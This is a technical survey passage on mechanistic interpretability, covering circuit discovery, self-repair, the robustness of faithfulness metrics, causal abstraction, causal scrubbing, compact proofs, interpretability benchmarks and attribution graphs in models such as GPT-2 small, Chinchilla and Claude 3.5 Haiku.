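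Some recent work aims for stronger guarantees, as in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). Researchers have also begun to use AI agents to find circuits, but it is hard to test an agent on a famous circuit because it may just be remembering what it has read. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which OpenAI's GPT-5 describes the name-copying circuit, including the name movers, the S-inhibition heads and the numbers of particular induction heads. The answer wrongly credits the work to Anthropic instead of researchers at Redwood Research and Berkeley. It also describes the S-inhibition heads as suppressing John's logit directly, whereas Wang and colleagues found that they act through the name movers' queries.

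### When other parts take over

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. To check that they hadn't missed any name movers, they switched off the three they had found and expected the behaviour to disappear, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Of the eight heads that took over, four had already behaved much like name movers, and two had attended equally to both names.

The researchers guessed that dropout was responsible, because it randomly turns off parts of a network during training and so encourages the network to develop backups. But *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that even in models trained without dropout, when one attention layer was ablated, another made up for some of the loss. The paper studied factual recall, and also found that late MLP layers lower the logit of the most likely token in this setting.

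Compensation, or self-repair, occurs on ordinary text as well as on special prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads in several families of models on text from the whole training distribution. Later parts of the model usually restored only some of a head's direct effect, and the amount varied widely between prompts. Sometimes they overcorrected, moving the output beyond where it had been before the ablation.

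Rushing and Nanda traced part of the repair to the division in the final layer normalisation. Suppose one head adds 3 in the direction of the right answer, other parts add 4 in the same direction, and the rest of the stream has length 5 in unrelated directions. If normalisation divides by the total length, which is about 8.6, the answer scores 7/8.6 = 0.81. Removing the head reduces the length to about 6.4, so the score is 4/6.4 = 0.62. With the original divisor, it would have been 4/8.6 = 0.47. The smaller divisor therefore offsets almost half of the drop in score, even though no other part of the model has replaced the head's contribution.

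A few neurons also contribute through what Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. They normally cancel part of what a head writes, and they cancel less when the head is switched off.

Similar cancelling happens between whole layers. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream with nothing ablated. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the contributions of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If both contributions have the same length, the second layer cancels about a fifth of what the first one added. Changing the strength of a layer's contribution changed the next layer's correction roughly in proportion.

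Removing a layer in such a model therefore also removes the correction. If a layer adds 10 to a logit and the next layer subtracts 2 in response, removing the first layer lowers the logit by 8. This cannot explain the backup name movers, because GPT-2 was one of the two families that did not show the pattern.

Because of self-repair, removing a part can have little effect even if the part matters a great deal in normal use. Self-repair also makes circuits hard to check. Wang and colleagues built a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's 3.56, while their 26-head circuit's was off by 0.46, so a test of faithfulness alone would favor the less complete circuit.

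This is why they also ran a harder test, called completeness, which removes the same heads from both the circuit and the model. A full test would have to try every subset of the 26 heads, about 67 million. The circuit looked complete when they removed random subsets or whole types of head. Their search did find subsets whose removal made it look incomplete, but these were mostly mixtures of heads with no obvious meaning.

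Even the definition of completeness has odd consequences. Niels and Iván show in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* that removing parts from an incomplete circuit can make it complete. For example, suppose head A produces the answer and head B only suppresses a backup head C. The circuit {A, B} fails the test because removing B activates C in the model but not in the circuit. The circuit {A} passes because the test no longer removes B. When A is removed, B still suppresses C in the model, so neither the model nor the circuit produces the answer.

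### What a faithfulness score depends on

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* recalculated the name-copying circuit's faithfulness, originally reported as 87%, using other reasonable measurement choices. Some gave scores above 100% and others below 0%, although the circuit and the model were the same.

Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges but tested it by replacing the outputs of whole heads. Testing the edges instead, at the token positions the circuit specifies, gave a median score well above 100%, which is worrying because this version best matches their hypothesis. The score was lower when the replacement values came from a single paired prompt instead of an average, or when the ablation covered every token position. It increased with the number of prompts in the average.

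The score also depends on whether we average or divide first. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.4. If we average first and then divide, the circuit recovers 1.7/2.05 = 83% of the full model's logit difference. If we calculate a percentage for each prompt and then average, we get 75% and 400%, which average to 238%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gives the lower score for their circuit as well. Averaging first also hides how widely the scores varied across individual prompts, with outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

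Some of these choices also change what the experiment tests. Replacing a head's output with its average over similar sentences removes the information about which name to give but keeps the information that a name belongs there. Setting the output to zero removes both. A circuit that passes the first test explains how the model chooses between names, but one that passes the second must also explain why the model outputs a name at all.

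The same ambiguity exists even when researchers know the program. In the Tracr model that calculates the fraction of tokens that are "x", one edge carries only token positions. Positions are the same in every prompt, so substituting the value from another prompt changes nothing and the edge looks unnecessary, but setting it to zero breaks the program. Conmy and colleagues included this edge in the correct circuit but searched with methods that substitute values from other prompts, so the methods appeared to miss part of the circuit. When the definition of the correct circuit and the search both used the same kind of ablation, all three methods they had compared recovered the circuit perfectly.

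Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced single scores with formal statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether every part of the circuit is needed. They tested six published circuits. The synthetic circuits, which researchers had hard-coded into the model, met these ideals, while those found in trained transformers met them only to varying degrees. The tests can therefore identify a clean circuit, and the trained models seem not to contain very clean ones, at least at the level at which people had described them.

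A good score also applies only to the prompts it was measured on. When John is the one who acts, the name-copying circuit scores higher on sentences that begin with "John and Mary" than on those that begin with "Mary and John". When a sentence mentions Mary a second time, the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which the published account does not cover. Circuit studies mostly use single sentences, and longer texts may involve other mechanisms. Patrawala and colleagues found about one additional correction between neighbouring layers for every 1,000 tokens of context.

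### A single head that seems to hold every fact

Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Architecture, Not Scale* that the difficulty of isolating a circuit depends more on the type of attention than on the model's size. Researchers have generally expected circuits to be harder to isolate in larger models. The study compares Pythia models, in which every head has its own keys and values, with Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. In this design, several query heads share one set of keys and values, called a key-value head, which saves memory when the model runs. Most leading models with public designs share keys and values in this or a similar way.

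Venkatesh removed heads one after another, starting with the most important, until performance on a task had fallen by 80%:

| Model | Query heads per key-value head | Removals for name-copying | Removals for induction | Removals for factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1 | 5 | no working induction | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1 | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1 | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
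| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The factual recall column uses facts that all the models in a family know, such as the capital of France. Removing one key-value head from the first layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B reduced its accuracy on these questions to 1.7%. Venkatesh's explanation is that sharing keys and values makes many heads depend on a few key-value heads, which concentrates the circuit there. If this is right, many large models could be easier to analyse than researchers had feared.

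But a removal switches off a different number of query heads in the two families. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, each removal switches off six, half of the layer. The five "heads" with the largest effect on name-copying in this model all share one key-value head, so they are one ablation counted five times. For induction, six removals could switch off as many as 36 query heads, more than the 22 needed in Pythia-1.4B. A fairer comparison would also remove Pythia's heads in groups of six. The difference in factual recall is so large that it would probably remain.

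The location of the damage is a bigger problem because every later layer depends on the first layer's output. Removing half of the first layer's attention gives the rest of the model inputs unlike any it received in training, so the model can fail at a task even if the removed attention didn't perform the computation being studied. On name-copying, the same kind of ablation in Qwen2.5-1.5B changed the logit difference from 1.37 to −1.03. If the ablation had only removed information about the names, the difference should have been close to zero, but it was negative, meaning the model favored the wrong name.

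Venkatesh's controls removed heads from other layers and did little harm. This shows that the first layer matters more than those layers, but not that it matters specifically for facts. Measuring the model's loss on ordinary text after the first-layer ablation would help test that. Another useful check would be to patch the head's activation instead of removing the head. If the head carries the relevant information, giving it the activation from a question about Italy's capital should make the model answer "Rome" when asked for the capital of France.

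General damage would also explain why the same head ranked highest for both easy and hard facts, which Venkatesh interprets as a sign of a stable circuit. But it would not explain everything in the table. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the bottleneck for name-copying is in the last layer, which has no later layers to disrupt, and the induction heads in the larger Qwen models are mostly in the middle layers.

The two families also differ in training data, tokeniser and training method, and Venkatesh gave them differently worded questions about facts. Venkatesh accepts that the study cannot separate the effects of architecture from those of training, and that doing so would take matched models trained with and without shared keys and values. Some of the numbers are also fragile. Pythia-6.9B needed 93 removals on the shared facts but only 4 on a longer list of facts that this model could recall. For factual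 recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the text reports 8 removals but the results table lists 1. This discrepancy matters because Venkatesh argues that the circuit abruptly collapses to a single bottleneck between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

### How hard the search is in principle

Better experiments would still leave an enormous number of candidate circuits. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and therefore about $2 \times 10^{43}$ possible sets of heads. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked whether a clever algorithm could avoid searching through most of the possibilities. They studied networks made only of MLP layers, with single neurons as the parts:

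| Question | For one given input | For all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Do some $u$ or fewer neurons reproduce the network's output on their own? | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Does removing some $u$ or fewer neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the removal of any $k$ or fewer neurons from a given set? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| How many circuits of a given size reproduce the output? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
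| Which circuit reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron it cannot do without? | solvable in polynomial time | unknown |

A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. "Fast" means that the running time grows as a polynomial in the size of the problem. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists (the conjecture that P ≠ NP). The other labels in the first four rows describe problems that are at least as hard, or hard in a closely related way. For the questions about the smallest circuit and the smallest damaging ablation, Adolfi and colleagues also rule out several kinds of fast approximation.

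The $\Sigma_2^p$ entry means that finding a small circuit that works on every input is probably harder than finding one that works on a given input. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why circuits can look faithful on a test set and then fail on other inputs.

The last row has a fast algorithm because it requires much less. If we remove the neurons one at a time, in any order, the output is right at the start and wrong once they are all gone, so some single removal must break it. The neurons left just before that removal form a working circuit, which fails without the next neuron in the order. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a point among 1,000 neurons in about ten tests. The circuit may still contain hundreds of useless neurons.

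Adolfi and colleagues think ACDC is suited to finding circuits of this kind. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the harder problems in general. That would explain why its circuits are often useful but larger than necessary, and why they vary so much between tasks.

A common way around hardness is to look for an algorithm whose running time grows quickly only with a quantity that stays small in practice, such as the number of layers. Adolfi and colleagues prove that most of these problems are W[1]-hard with respect to depth and several other quantities, which makes such algorithms unlikely. The third question in the table is an exception because it becomes manageable if the given set is small. Researchers can therefore check thoroughly whether a behaviour persists when any few neurons from a short list are switched off.

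W[1]-hardness is evidence of difficulty only if the conjecture FPT ≠ W[1] is true. This conjecture is connected to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the claim that solving the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time in the number of variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation.

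Adolfi and colleagues' results do not assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so they still hold as theorems after its refutation. The NP-hardness results imply difficulty only if P ≠ NP, which is still open, so they are as strong as before. The W[1]-hardness results are now weaker evidence of difficulty, because the hypothesis would have implied FPT ≠ W[1]. Its refutation removes that argument for the conjecture but does not show that the conjecture is false.

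It also doesn't make circuit search faster in practice. One can translate the NP-complete problems in the table into 3-SAT, but the new algorithms help only with astronomically large inputs. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's faster version is just an exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses.

The hardness results describe the worst case, and trained networks might have a structure that makes their circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues consider this possible but think the mixed record of existing methods is evidence against it. Their theorems also concern neurons in MLP layers, so they apply to a search for circuits of neurons in a transformer's MLP layers but do not show how hard it is to search among a few hundred attention heads. For the NP-complete questions about a single input, translating them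 into a logic problem may help, because existing solvers often handle large practical cases well.

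## Testing whether a proposed algorithm is the right one

Circuit discovery produces a list of parts. To show that those parts run a particular algorithm, researchers need a test that a wrong algorithm would fail. The weakest test compares outputs on familiar inputs, and the strongest is a mathematical proof. Most published work uses tests between these two in strength.

### From matching outputs to swapping variables

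Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a network small enough to check by hand. Its input is two pairs of numbers, and it should answer "yes" if the numbers match in both pairs or in neither. The first layer has four hidden units:

$$\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2),\quad \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1),\quad \text{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4),\quad \text{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3)$$

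The first two add up to $a = |x_1 - x_2|$ and the last two to $b = |x_3 - x_4|$. The remaining layers calculate

$$y = \text{ReLU}\big(|a - b| - 0.99\,(a + b)\big)$$

and the answer is "yes" if $y$ is zero. The obvious algorithm to propose is that the network compares the numbers in each pair and then compares the two results.

If the inputs are only 0s and 1s, the network's output matches this algorithm's on all 16 of them. It also matches the output of a rival algorithm that compares $x_1$ with $x_3$ and $x_2$ with $x_4$. On these inputs, both algorithms are equivalent to checking whether the number of 1s is even, so testing on them can't distinguish the two.

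New inputs can distinguish between the two algorithms. On 1, 2, 1, 3 the network answers "yes", as the first algorithm predicts, whereas the rival would answer "no". New inputs can also provide evidence against the first algorithm. Neither pair in 0, 1, 0, 200 matches, so the answer should be "yes", but $y$ is 0.01 and the network answers "no". It makes this mistake whenever the difference within one pair is more than 199 times the difference within the other. Longer texts serve the same purpose for transformers. One example is the nested lists that Gao and colleagues used.

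A stronger test is to intervene on the network. The proposed algorithm has a variable for whether the first pair matches. If the first two hidden units encode that variable, copying their values from a run on one input into a run on another should change the network's output in the same way that copying the variable changes the algorithm's output.

| Run | First two units | Last two units | $y$ | Answer |
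|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.01 | no |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | no |
| First run, with the first two units from the second | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | yes |

Both original answers are "no", but the swap produces a "yes". The proposed algorithm predicts this, because neither pair counts as matching after the swap. The rival algorithm cannot pass a test like this one, because it depends on whether $x_1$ equals $x_3$. That is true for 0, 0, 0, 0 and false for 1, 1, 0, 0, but all four hidden units are zero in both cases, so they cannot encode the difference.

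Causal abstraction is the general theory behind such swaps. Let $L$ be the network and $H$ the algorithm. A map $\tau$ translates the network's internal states into values of the algorithm's variables, and $\omega$ translates each intervention $i$ on the network into one on the algorithm. The algorithm abstracts the network if

$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention considered. In words, intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and intervening on the algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this equation alone does not say where the network represents each variable. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, gives every variable its own separate part of the network, as in the table.

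Trained networks rarely store a variable in its own neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained on the pairs task in which no sets of neurons matched the algorithm's variables until the activations were rotated. The usual method for finding such a rotation is distributed alignment search. It trains the rotation so that swapping a few of the rotated coordinates changes the output as the algorithm predicts. Researchers score the result by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer.

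A low score does not prove that the algorithm is absent. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes that researchers can miss structure by testing the wrong alignments. Interpreting a high score also requires assumptions. *Position* (2026) lists several that patching studies often leave unstated, such as the assumption that a patch does not activate a dormant parallel circuit.

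### Can any algorithm be matched to any network?

A rotation is a simple map, but the definition of causal abstraction allows maps of any complexity. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without a limit on the map's complexity, almost any algorithm can be matched perfectly to almost any network that produces the right outputs.

The proof relies on how freely the map can be chosen. If every input puts the network in a different internal state, a complicated enough map can identify the input from the state and compute the algorithm's variables itself. After a swap, it can return an internal state selected only because it leads to the required output. The network contributes little beyond a distinct state for each input and a way to produce every output.

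The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can.
- No layer gives two inputs the same internal state.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network already solves the task.

The small network above breaks the second assumption because its first layer gives the same output for 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 0, 0, so even an unlimited map could not make the rival algorithm fit. Transformers don't offer this protection. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random initial weights almost surely keeps all inputs distinct.

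They also trained such maps using Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and the name-copying task. The proposed algorithm had one variable, for whether the names come in the order "Mary, John, Mary" or "Mary, John, John". With a flexible non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even in models with random weights. Those models cannot do the task, so the map had evidently learned to do it itself.

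The most direct reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's progress on the task. We would hope to see this if the maps were detecting something the model had learned. But Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify this intuition formally, and the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so the maps may also have learned part of the task.

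*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* restricts the map further, to linear functions that cannot lengthen any vector, so it cannot amplify a weak signal. Such restrictions can miss variables that a model stores in some other way. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store sequences non-linearly, though in 2025 they knew of no variable stored this way in a pretrained large language model.

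Geiger and colleagues instead reply that a network does, in a minimal sense, implement every algorithm that some map can match to it, but that such a match is a poor explanation. People want explanations that predict what a network will do on inputs they have not tried, and a map that has memorised its training examples cannot do this. In Sutter and colleagues' experiment, the non-linear map failed when the test sentences used names that had not occurred in training. Testing on new kinds of input is therefore a better way to rule out an artificial match than adding more swaps of the same kind, and it does not require researchers to know in advance how the model stores its variables.

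### Causal scrubbing

The swaps above test whether changing a variable changes the output as predicted. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced the reverse test, which replaces everything that is replaceable under a proposed explanation and checks that performance stays the same.

Suppose an explanation says that a network receives three numbers and answers "true" if the first or second is above 3. One part, A, checks the first number, another part checks the second, and the third number is irrelevant. If this is right, A's output on the input 5, 6, 7 should be interchangeable with its output on 8, 0, 4, because the first number is above 3 in both. And since A is supposed to check only the first number, whatever it receives from the second and third can be replaced with values from any other input. Causal scrubbing makes all the permitted replacements at once, choosing the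 substitute inputs at random, and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

Vague explanations pass more easily than detailed ones because each additional claim lets the test replace more activations. Redwood Research tested an explanation of a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. A version that described what three attention heads compute, and how two of them compute it, recovered 88% of the model's performance. Adding the details for the third head reduced this to 72%. In the most detailed version, a single run combined activations from up to 51 inputs.

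In a two-layer attention-only model, the simple rule for induction heads recovered only 35% of the performance on text where copying was likely to help. A revised rule recovered 86%. It let the head match three consecutive tokens instead of one, let its queries and values use the first layer's output, and treated three first-layer heads separately. The three-line RASP program therefore describes these heads poorly in that model, although they do find earlier occurrences of the current token and copy what followed.

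Causal scrubbing can still pass a wrong explanation. If two properties always occur together in the data, swapping inputs that share one also preserves the other, so the test cannot show which one the model uses. It can also give too high a score to an explanation that leaves out parts that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small, because scrambling those parts may improve the model's performance. The test can be too strict when a part represents a continuous quantity, because it allows swaps only between inputs with exactly the same value.

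Few researchers have adopted the method. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop it, later wrote that explanations look bad under the method because they are unimpressive, and that the results helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability. Another researcher replied that the published account of modular addition had held up quite well. Even the weight-sparse models, which were built to be readable, fall short of the method's standard. Gao and colleagues found that just one of the method's two conditions was much harder to meet than the mean ablation test they used instead.

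### Random and worst-case ablation

Causal scrubbing picks its replacements at random, so it measures how well an explanation holds up on average. Suppose an explanation calls 20 parts unnecessary, but the output breaks for only one combination of kept and removed parts. Each random trial has about a one-in-a-million chance of testing that combination. A gradient-based search for larger errors may find it quickly.

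This is why Bushnaq and colleagues trained their decomposition of a language model's weights against such searches as well as random ablations. They want to combine explanations of single texts into an explanation of the whole model. If one set of pieces explains the model's output on one text and a second set explains its output on another, the model should still handle both texts with both sets switched on. That works only if the pieces a text doesn't need do no harm, whichever combination of them is switched on.

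Their decomposition does much better on the random test than under a search for harmful ablations. Ablating unnecessary pieces at random raised the model's loss by only 0.13. After 20 steps of the search, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40.2, so the output no longer resembled the original.

Requiring an explanation to hold no matter which unnecessary pieces are removed may be too strict. A model might have 10,000 unnecessary pieces, half of which each add 0.01 to a logit while the other half each subtract 0.01. Removing a random half of them typically changes the logit by about 0.5, because most of the effects cancel. Removing exactly the pieces that add to the logit lowers it by 50, so the explanation fails even though the pieces barely matter in ordinary use. Bushnaq and colleagues do not settle how much robustness is enough.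 They suggest requiring it for the ablations that researchers are likely to perform, which makes the standard depend on what the explanation is for.

### Compact proofs

A proof covers every case, including those that no search would find. The simplest way to prove that a network is accurate is to run it on every possible input, but this requires no understanding of the network and usually takes far too much computation.

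Understanding the network can make the proof shorter. Suppose the inputs to the pairs network are whole numbers from 0 to 99. There are 100 million possible combinations, but the formula for $y$ covers them all in three cases. If both differences are zero, so is $y$. If only one is zero, $y$ is 0.01 times the other, so the answer is "no". If neither is zero, the larger is at most 99 times the smaller, well below the ratio of 199 at which mistakes begin, so the answer is "yes".

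Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned this idea into a test of explanations. As *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method, a program takes the model's weights and an explanation, and returns an accuracy the model is guaranteed to reach. If the explanation is wrong, the guarantee is still true but weak. A good explanation should give a high guarantee from a short calculation.

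Researchers trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer, one attention head, no MLP layer and a residual stream 32 numbers wide. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention weight relative to the others by about 3.4, so among 41, 40, 40 and 40, the 41 gets about 53% of the attention and each 40 gets about 16%.

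| Proof | Understanding used | Approximate operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | none | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | the model splits into a QK circuit, an OV circuit and a direct path | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | also, attention grows with the size of the number | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force because it only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers. To see why, suppose a wrong answer's lead over the right one is $M + Q + T + U$, where $M$ comes from the largest number, $Q$ from the last token and $T$ and $U$ from the other two. The model is right if the total is negative. If it is right when both of the other tokens contribute $T$, and also when both contribute $U$, then

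$$M + Q + T + U = \tfrac{1}{2}(M + Q + 2T) + \tfrac{1}{2}(M + Q + 2U) < 0$$

so the mixed sequence needs no separate check. This works because softmax attention adds up contributions and then divides by a positive number. The order of the tokens has a small effect, which the proof covers by assuming the worst order.

The shorter proofs have weaker guarantees because a proof has to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. They tried 102 proof strategies, and among shorter proofs of similar length, the guarantee was usually better when the model's QK circuit was close to the simple form described in the explanation. But when they approximated each matrix in that circuit separately, the worst-case errors multiplied until the guarantee was worthless, although the actual errors were small. They suspect that there is often no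 short explanation of why such errors cancel in practice. If so, a correct account of the algorithm might still not give a useful proof.

Attempts to scale up have met the same problem. The proofs for permutation networks gave a strong guarantee for fewer than half of them, although those networks have only one hidden layer, and a person had to write the proof strategy. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to automate this step for a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. It uses a crosscoder, which reconstructs the activations of many layers from a single set of features. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the largest possible error after layer $l$, $K_l$ is the most by which the layer can stretch a difference, and $\delta_l$ is the error it adds, then

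$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l$$

If every layer can triple an error, four layers can multiply it by 81. The method gives a meaningful bound within a single MLP layer but none for the whole model. One reason is that the proof treats each neuron as if a single feature controlled it, but the strongest feature supplies on average only 30% of the neuron's input from features. Training the crosscoder with a penalty for mixing features raised this share to 80% but increased reconstruction error by 20%.

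Researchers can also settle for a proof about fewer inputs. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) certify that an observation about attention on a single input holds for every sufficiently small perturbation of that input. This is stronger than testing a sample of perturbations, but it doesn't establish what the model does on a different sentence.

### Benchmarks with known answers

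The tests also need checking, ideally on models whose algorithm is known. Models compiled with Tracr meet this condition, but their weights are unrealistically tidy. *InterpBench* (2024) offers 85 "semi-synthetic" transformers. Each is an ordinary transformer trained to respond to swaps of its heads and MLP layers as a compiled model does, so its circuit is known even though its weights come from gradient descent. The benchmark also includes a six-layer model trained to implement a simplified version of the name-copying circuit from GPT-2 small.

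A method that fails on these models has a clear problem, but success is harder to interpret. The models may favor circuit-discovery methods, because most of those methods work by making swaps and the planted circuits were trained to behave well under swaps. Hard-coded circuits also did better than learned ones on the statistical tests by Shi and colleagues. For two of the six circuits, the researchers could remove 20% of the edges and the circuit still approximated the model about as well. A method could recover every planted circuit and still poorly describe a circuit that training produced on its own.

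*MIB*, a mechanistic interpretability benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), compares methods on four tasks and five models, four of which are ordinary language models. The fifth is an InterpBench transformer with a known circuit built into it, so the benchmark can check a proposed circuit against that one. The complete circuits of the other four are unknown, so the benchmark judges a method's result on them by how well it performs. In one track, methods find circuits, and the benchmark measures the circuits' faithfulness over a range of sizes. In the other, methods locate where a model represents a given variable, and the benchmark tests that location by swapping activations between inputs.

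Gradient-based attribution and trained masks were best at finding circuits. Distributed alignment search was best at finding an algorithm's variables, although it has the advantage of being trained on the variable it is used to find. Features from sparse autoencoders were no better than plain neurons for finding variables.

Later entries improved on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out parts with unstable effects helped to find circuits. The substantial gains in finding variables came from methods that use non-linear functions. These methods may have found variables that a rotation misses, but Sutter and colleagues' results suggest that a more flexible map may instead do more of the task itself. Running the same methods on models with random weights, and on inputs unlike those used to train the map, would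 help to distinguish these explanations.

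## Tracing attention in large deployed language models

The strictest tests of a proposed algorithm work only on small models. For the language models that companies offer to the public, researchers have mostly settled for tracing how a model handles particular prompts. The companies that own the models have made the most detailed attempts, since outsiders usually can't inspect the weights.

### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

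Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, applied the methods used on GPT-2 small to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads. They studied how it answers multiple-choice questions with options labelled A to D. They needed a large model because the 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla got 26%, about chance, when it had to give the letter. It got 32% when judged on the text of the answers, so it apparently has some of the knowledge but can't turn an answer into its letter. The large version got 68% when giving the letter and 65% when judged on the text.

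Lieberum and colleagues multiplied the output of every head and MLP layer by the unembedding matrix to measure its direct contribution to the correct letter's logit. This takes one run of the model instead of one per component. Only 45 components, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers, supplied 80% of the positive contributions. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all 45 with their outputs on a question with a different answer, the model mostly gave that question's answer. To this extent, the methods worked as well in a model with 70 billion parameters as they had in one with 117 million.

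Some heads, called "correct letter" heads, attend from the end of the prompt to the right answer's label and copy it. Earlier heads move information from the text of the right answer to the final position, where it enters the queries of the correct letter heads. This resembles name-copying in GPT-2 small, where S-inhibition heads influence where the name mover heads attend by changing their queries.

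To find out what the queries and keys represent, Lieberum and colleagues subtracted the average query from each query and the average key from each key. Only the dot product of the remainders distinguished right labels from wrong ones. They could compress these remainders from 128 dimensions to three without making the heads less effective. Three is the fewest dimensions in which four points can all be equally far apart, and the keys of the four labels lay near the corners of a tetrahedron.

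The researchers guessed that these dimensions stand for "Nth item in a list". Changing the punctuation between the options made no difference, which fits this guess. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters such as O, E, B and P, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss, so the representation is partly general and partly specific to the usual letters. Chinchilla did the task badly anyway with the labels 1 to 4, so that test reveals little. Lieberum and colleagues wrote the heads' operation as a few lines of pseudocode, but warned that its variable names are only roughly right. They knew where the heads attend and what the heads copy, but couldn't reliably predict what the heads would do with new labels.

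### How an attribution graph is made

Whole heads and MLP layers do many unrelated jobs, which makes them hard to describe. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced a method that traces smaller units, the features of a cross-layer transcoder. This is a network that learns to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLP layers using features of which only a few are active at a time. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. If $x^\ell$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations and the reconstructed MLP output are

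$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where JumpReLU sets every number below a learned threshold to zero. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a model that is easier to read but less accurate. In an 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. (Ameisen and colleagues had left out the easy ones, where the original was more than 80% confident.)

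They therefore build a separate version for each prompt they study. They add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP output, and they fix the attention patterns and the divisors in layer normalisation at the original model's values. These changes guarantee that the version's output matches the original's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two compute the output in the same way.

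With attention and normalisation fixed, each active feature affects later ones linearly. If a source feature $s$ has activation $a_s$, its effect on a target $t$ is $a_s w_{s \to t}$, where $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the routes between them through the residual stream and the heads' OV circuits. The input to a feature is the sum of these effects. An attribution graph shows the features as points and the effects as arrows.

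Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the last step removes the features and arrows that have little influence on the output. The default settings remove about nine tenths of the points and reduce the amount of behaviour explained by about 20%. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

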